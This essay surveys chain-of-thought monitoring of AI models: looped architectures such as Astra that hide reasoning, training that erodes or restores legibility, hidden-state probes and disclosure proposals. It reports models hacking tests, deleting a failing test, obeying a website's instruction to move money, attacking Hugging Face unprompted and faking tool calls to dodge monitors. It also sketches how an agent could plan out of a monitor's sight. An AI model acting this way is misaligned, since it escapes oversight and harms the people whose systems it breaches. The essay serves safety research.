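One proposal is to have a monitor read a model's reasoning along with other relevant information and flag anything suspicious. The developer can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or investigate further.

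Their argument starts from the fact that, in a standard transformer, any long enough chain of steps has to pass through the text. A model could in principle give its words private meanings, but pretraining on human writing leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as people do. So on hard tasks some of the real reasoning has to appear in the text, and by default people can follow it.

This matters for safety if the most harmful actions are hard tasks. An AI agent that tried to copy its own weights to an outside server would have to find the files, work out which logs record the transfer and pick a time when nobody is monitoring it. If it can't do all that reasoning in its hidden states, it has to write some of the plan down. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks probably require written reasoning, but they leave the question open, and some dangerous actions need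 little reasoning at all.

Models also write down things they don't need to. They have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, and one explained that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. This may be partly because training usually rewards a reasoning model for its final answer and doesn't grade the chain of thought, so a model that has learned to keep bad intentions out of its answers may still reveal them in its reasoning. A model can lose the habit of writing down more than it needs to, which makes the habit a weaker safeguard than a need to reason in writing. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far comes from the habit and how much from the need.

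OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Reading it also helps after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, 2026). OpenAI had trusted its sandbox to contain those runs and wasn't monitoring them properly, so the incident doesn't show whether a live monitor would have stopped the attack.

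### The alarm over a first step

According to Hashim, Greenblatt wrote that the report about Astra's looped layers, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kokotajlo responded with expletives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Some researchers therefore hold that no company should trade any monitorability for performance. That rule is easy to apply. If companies instead debate how many loops are too many, each can justify its own number by pointing to a rival's.

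Greenblatt also worried that a developer could train a model to use many loops, release it with few, and raise the number later under competitive pressure. This is technically plausible, since the research version of Inkling 2 Mini could make use of more loops than it was trained with.

The first of two good replies is that developers may have little reason to add many loops. Larger looped models such as Inkling 2 Mini and Loopie make only two or three passes, far fewer than Huginn. If extra loops keep bringing smaller gains, developers could stop adding them early. Nobody has published a test of this at the scale of the leading models.

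The second is that the 2025 paper suggests developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture whose reasoning people can't monitor, and document the decision if they deploy the model. It doesn't set the rule that critics accuse OpenAI of breaking. A stricter norm may still be wise, but its supporters have to argue for it separately.

Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring and has worked to preserve it since its first reasoning models. OpenAI researchers added that the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

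### An incomplete record can still give a warning

Critics of monitoring point out that a written chain of reasoning often omits what determined the answer. Korbak and colleagues accept this and cite several studies that found it, but they argue that a monitor needs only a useful signal, even if the chain isn't a faithful record.

Suppose a coding agent can't fix a failing test and deletes it. Its chain of thought might explain poorly how it found the file and why it gave up on a repair, but a monitor can still catch the deletion if the chain includes the words "simplest to remove the test". A chain that accurately describes 99 routine steps and leaves out the deletion is more faithful overall, but it doesn't help the monitor catch the deletion.

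A monitor doesn't have to be very precise, either. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. Among a million actions, 100 of them harmful, it would flag 80 harmful ones and about 20,000 harmless ones. Checking all of those by hand would be laborious, but having the model redo them would add only about 2 per cent to its work. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about retries, but add that the calculation changes if the model is trying to evade the monitor, because the monitor's misses are then no longer random.

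A suspicious chain of thought is good evidence of a problem, but finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence of safety, especially on tasks the model could do without writing. OpenAI calls monitorability a "core pillar" of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Some critics argue that the text gives developers false comfort and is too fragile to organise a safety strategy around. That is a fair objection to relying on monitoring alone, but not a good reason to discard the text, since developers would presumably go on building more capable models without it.

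### If it will fade anyway, why protect it?

Ordinary training can also make written reasoning less useful. Korbak and colleagues described several ways in 2025:

- Heavy reinforcement learning on final answers gives a model no incentive to stay legible, and its text may drift away from normal English.
- Penalties for long reasoning can teach a model to skip steps that a monitor needs.
- The same weights write the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may also make the reasoning look good.
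- If developers use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training, the misbehaviour that survives from one run to the next will tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

The 2026 measurements from OpenAI and from Taylor and colleagues suggest that the decline has begun. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) concedes that OpenAI is less and less able to rely on this kind of monitoring. According to draganover, both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing how to move beyond it.

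If better pretraining would cause the same loss of readable reasoning within a year, avoiding loops delays it by up to a year. The value of that delay depends on how quickly better safeguards arrive and how much performance a developer gives up in the meantime. The two losses may also add up, so loops could still do harm even if the loss from pretraining is unavoidable.

The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for a given question is

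$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $C$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ is the output and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If the coding agent is equally likely to repair the test or delete it, an observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If the chain lets the observer predict the choice with 95 per cent confidence, 0.29 bits remain, so the chain supplied 0.71.

The method was tested on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training that taught the model to fool a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, respectively. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the method made unsafe responses easier for monitors to predict. The reward uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. However, a chain of thought can help a monitor predict what a model will do without revealing why, and these results don't show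 how the method would work on a leading model that has learned to do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

The method also conflicts with a promise by OpenAI. The Decoder reports that the company has said it won't apply direct optimisation pressure to the reasoning of its frontier models, because doing so could stop the text reflecting the actual reasoning. Rewarding informative chains is direct pressure, though it favours chains that are more useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues had warned that a firm commitment to leave the chain alone could rule out better interventions.

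### How much does modest looping hide?

Thinking Machines' comparison of Inkling 2 Mini with an unlooped version showed real gains from looping. Kahn notes that many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models when Astra appeared. A developer that avoids looping to preserve monitorability may be giving up a much cheaper product.

Defenders of modest looping add that it leaves most of the reasoning in text. Running the layers twice adds no more depth than doubling their number would, and few people objected when ordinary models grew deeper. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, it must still write down long calculations. One rough early estimate is that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. That estimate assumes that repeating layers helps as much as adding new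 ones, which probably overstates the effect of loops.

This is less reassuring if an agent needs only a little hidden reasoning to escape oversight. During the Hugging Face attack, the models faked tool calls, the records of commands an agent runs and the results it gets back. An agent would only need to think of this trick without writing it down. It could then do the rest of its planning inside the faked calls, where a monitor might not look.

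The comparison with a deeper ordinary model can also fail because of how a looped model stores its cache. Suppose a model runs a block of layers three times per token. If each loop has its own cache, the first loop at a new token can read only first-loop results from earlier tokens, and results from later loops can reach it only through the text. To save memory, a developer might instead let the first loop read what the third loop stored. Each token could then continue where the previous one stopped, so 50 tokens would allow a chain of 150 passes through the block, even if the words were only filler. A limit on loops per token would not show how long this chain could get. Pachocki's factor of two is therefore reassuring only if it includes such routes.

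### Reading the hidden states directly

If models reason in vectors instead of text, monitors could try to read the vectors. The simplest tool is a probe, which needs so little compute that it can run on every token, but someone has to decide in advance what it should detect and collect labelled examples. A probe also returns only a score, whereas a person can read a flagged passage of written reasoning and judge whether the alarm makes sense.

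Decoding the whole content of a vector would be more useful, but the best results so far come from small models doing arithmetic. Even there, Dilgren and Wiegreffe sometimes found a correct solution in the vectors when the model's answer was wrong. A monitor that relied on the decoded steps would have missed those errors. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check because researchers know which numbers to expect, and they have no comparable list of intermediate values for a plan to deceive.

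Looped models may be easier to read than models that reason in continuous thoughts. If a model was trained with a varying number of loops, its state after each loop should already convert to a sensible next word, which a monitor could log. In an informal test of Ouro-2.6B, more than 95 per cent of tokens were the same after every loop. A monitor could focus on the tokens that changed, although many of those changes only affected phrasing. It would see only single words, with no explanation of why the model's prediction changed.

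In DiffusionGemma, readable tokens can carry the information between rounds of revision, so developers could make that channel readable and wouldn't need a decoder. This suits a model whose drafts already consist of words, but Coconut's continuous thoughts have no matching words that could replace them.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders come closest to restoring readable text. One fine-tuned copy of a model describes a hidden state in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have carried much of the hidden state's information. In principle this could work on any hidden state, including those inside a loop. But the two copies could develop a code that people misread, so good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description means what it appears to mean.

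An ordinary model has to use its written steps to finish a hard problem, so those steps tend to contain the information it needs. It doesn't use an autoencoder's description, so its reasoning doesn't depend on whether the description is right. Such tools can supplement written reasoning, and they work on ordinary models too, but they don't recreate the pressure that made written steps informative.

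### What developers could disclose

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) appeared a week after Astra's release. It asks companies for three things.

The first is a regular, independently verified report of how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, preferably measured by opaque serial depth. The report would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Verifiers could interview employees instead of inspecting the designs, and employees would have a way to report false statements. To protect trade secrets, companies could give the depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth. Pachocki's comparison has the same form but uses GPT-4, which isn't an open-weight model.

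Measuring depth can miss unreadable communication between agents, so Redwood also wants companies to say whether their agents exchange vectors or parts of their caches, and whether they store shared memories as vectors.

The second request is for evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, with outside experts seeing the unredacted results and running their own tests. In one test, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and a monitor tries to catch it doing the harmful one. The testers first tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally fine-tune the model to hide what it is doing. The fine-tuning matters because a model might deliberately do badly in the earlier stages.

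The third is a published policy. It would state which architectures a company considers risky, what evidence would show that one is safe to use, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research also wants companies to reveal roughly how much of their research goes into such architectures. Opaque depth can be calculated in advance, so a company could apply its policy before paying for a large training run.

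There is also a legal argument for disclosure. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that companies must not make their systems more capable if doing so makes them harder to scrutinise. It cites a series of 2026 incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to other organisations' systems.

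### Who has agreed to what

The 2025 paper recommends that developers evaluate monitorability, publish the results in system cards, as OpenAI did for Astra, and consider them when training and deploying models. These recommendations don't bind any company, because its authors signed as individuals.

The request has more force in the European Union, where, Constantin writes, the code of practice for general-purpose AI turns it into a filing to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees such models. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. A filing to a regulator is less useful to outside researchers than a public report.

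OpenAI still promises not to train directly on its models' reasoning, but it found that it had accidentally broken this promise by grading the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during reinforcement learning. It saw no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI has already published the relationship between perplexity and capability without chain of thought, which draganover wants from every leading lab.

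Outside scrutiny now goes beyond AISI's pre-release tests. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessors work on site, and the protocols include discussions with employees, much as Redwood had suggested for verifying depth. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information, which could well include details of the architecture.
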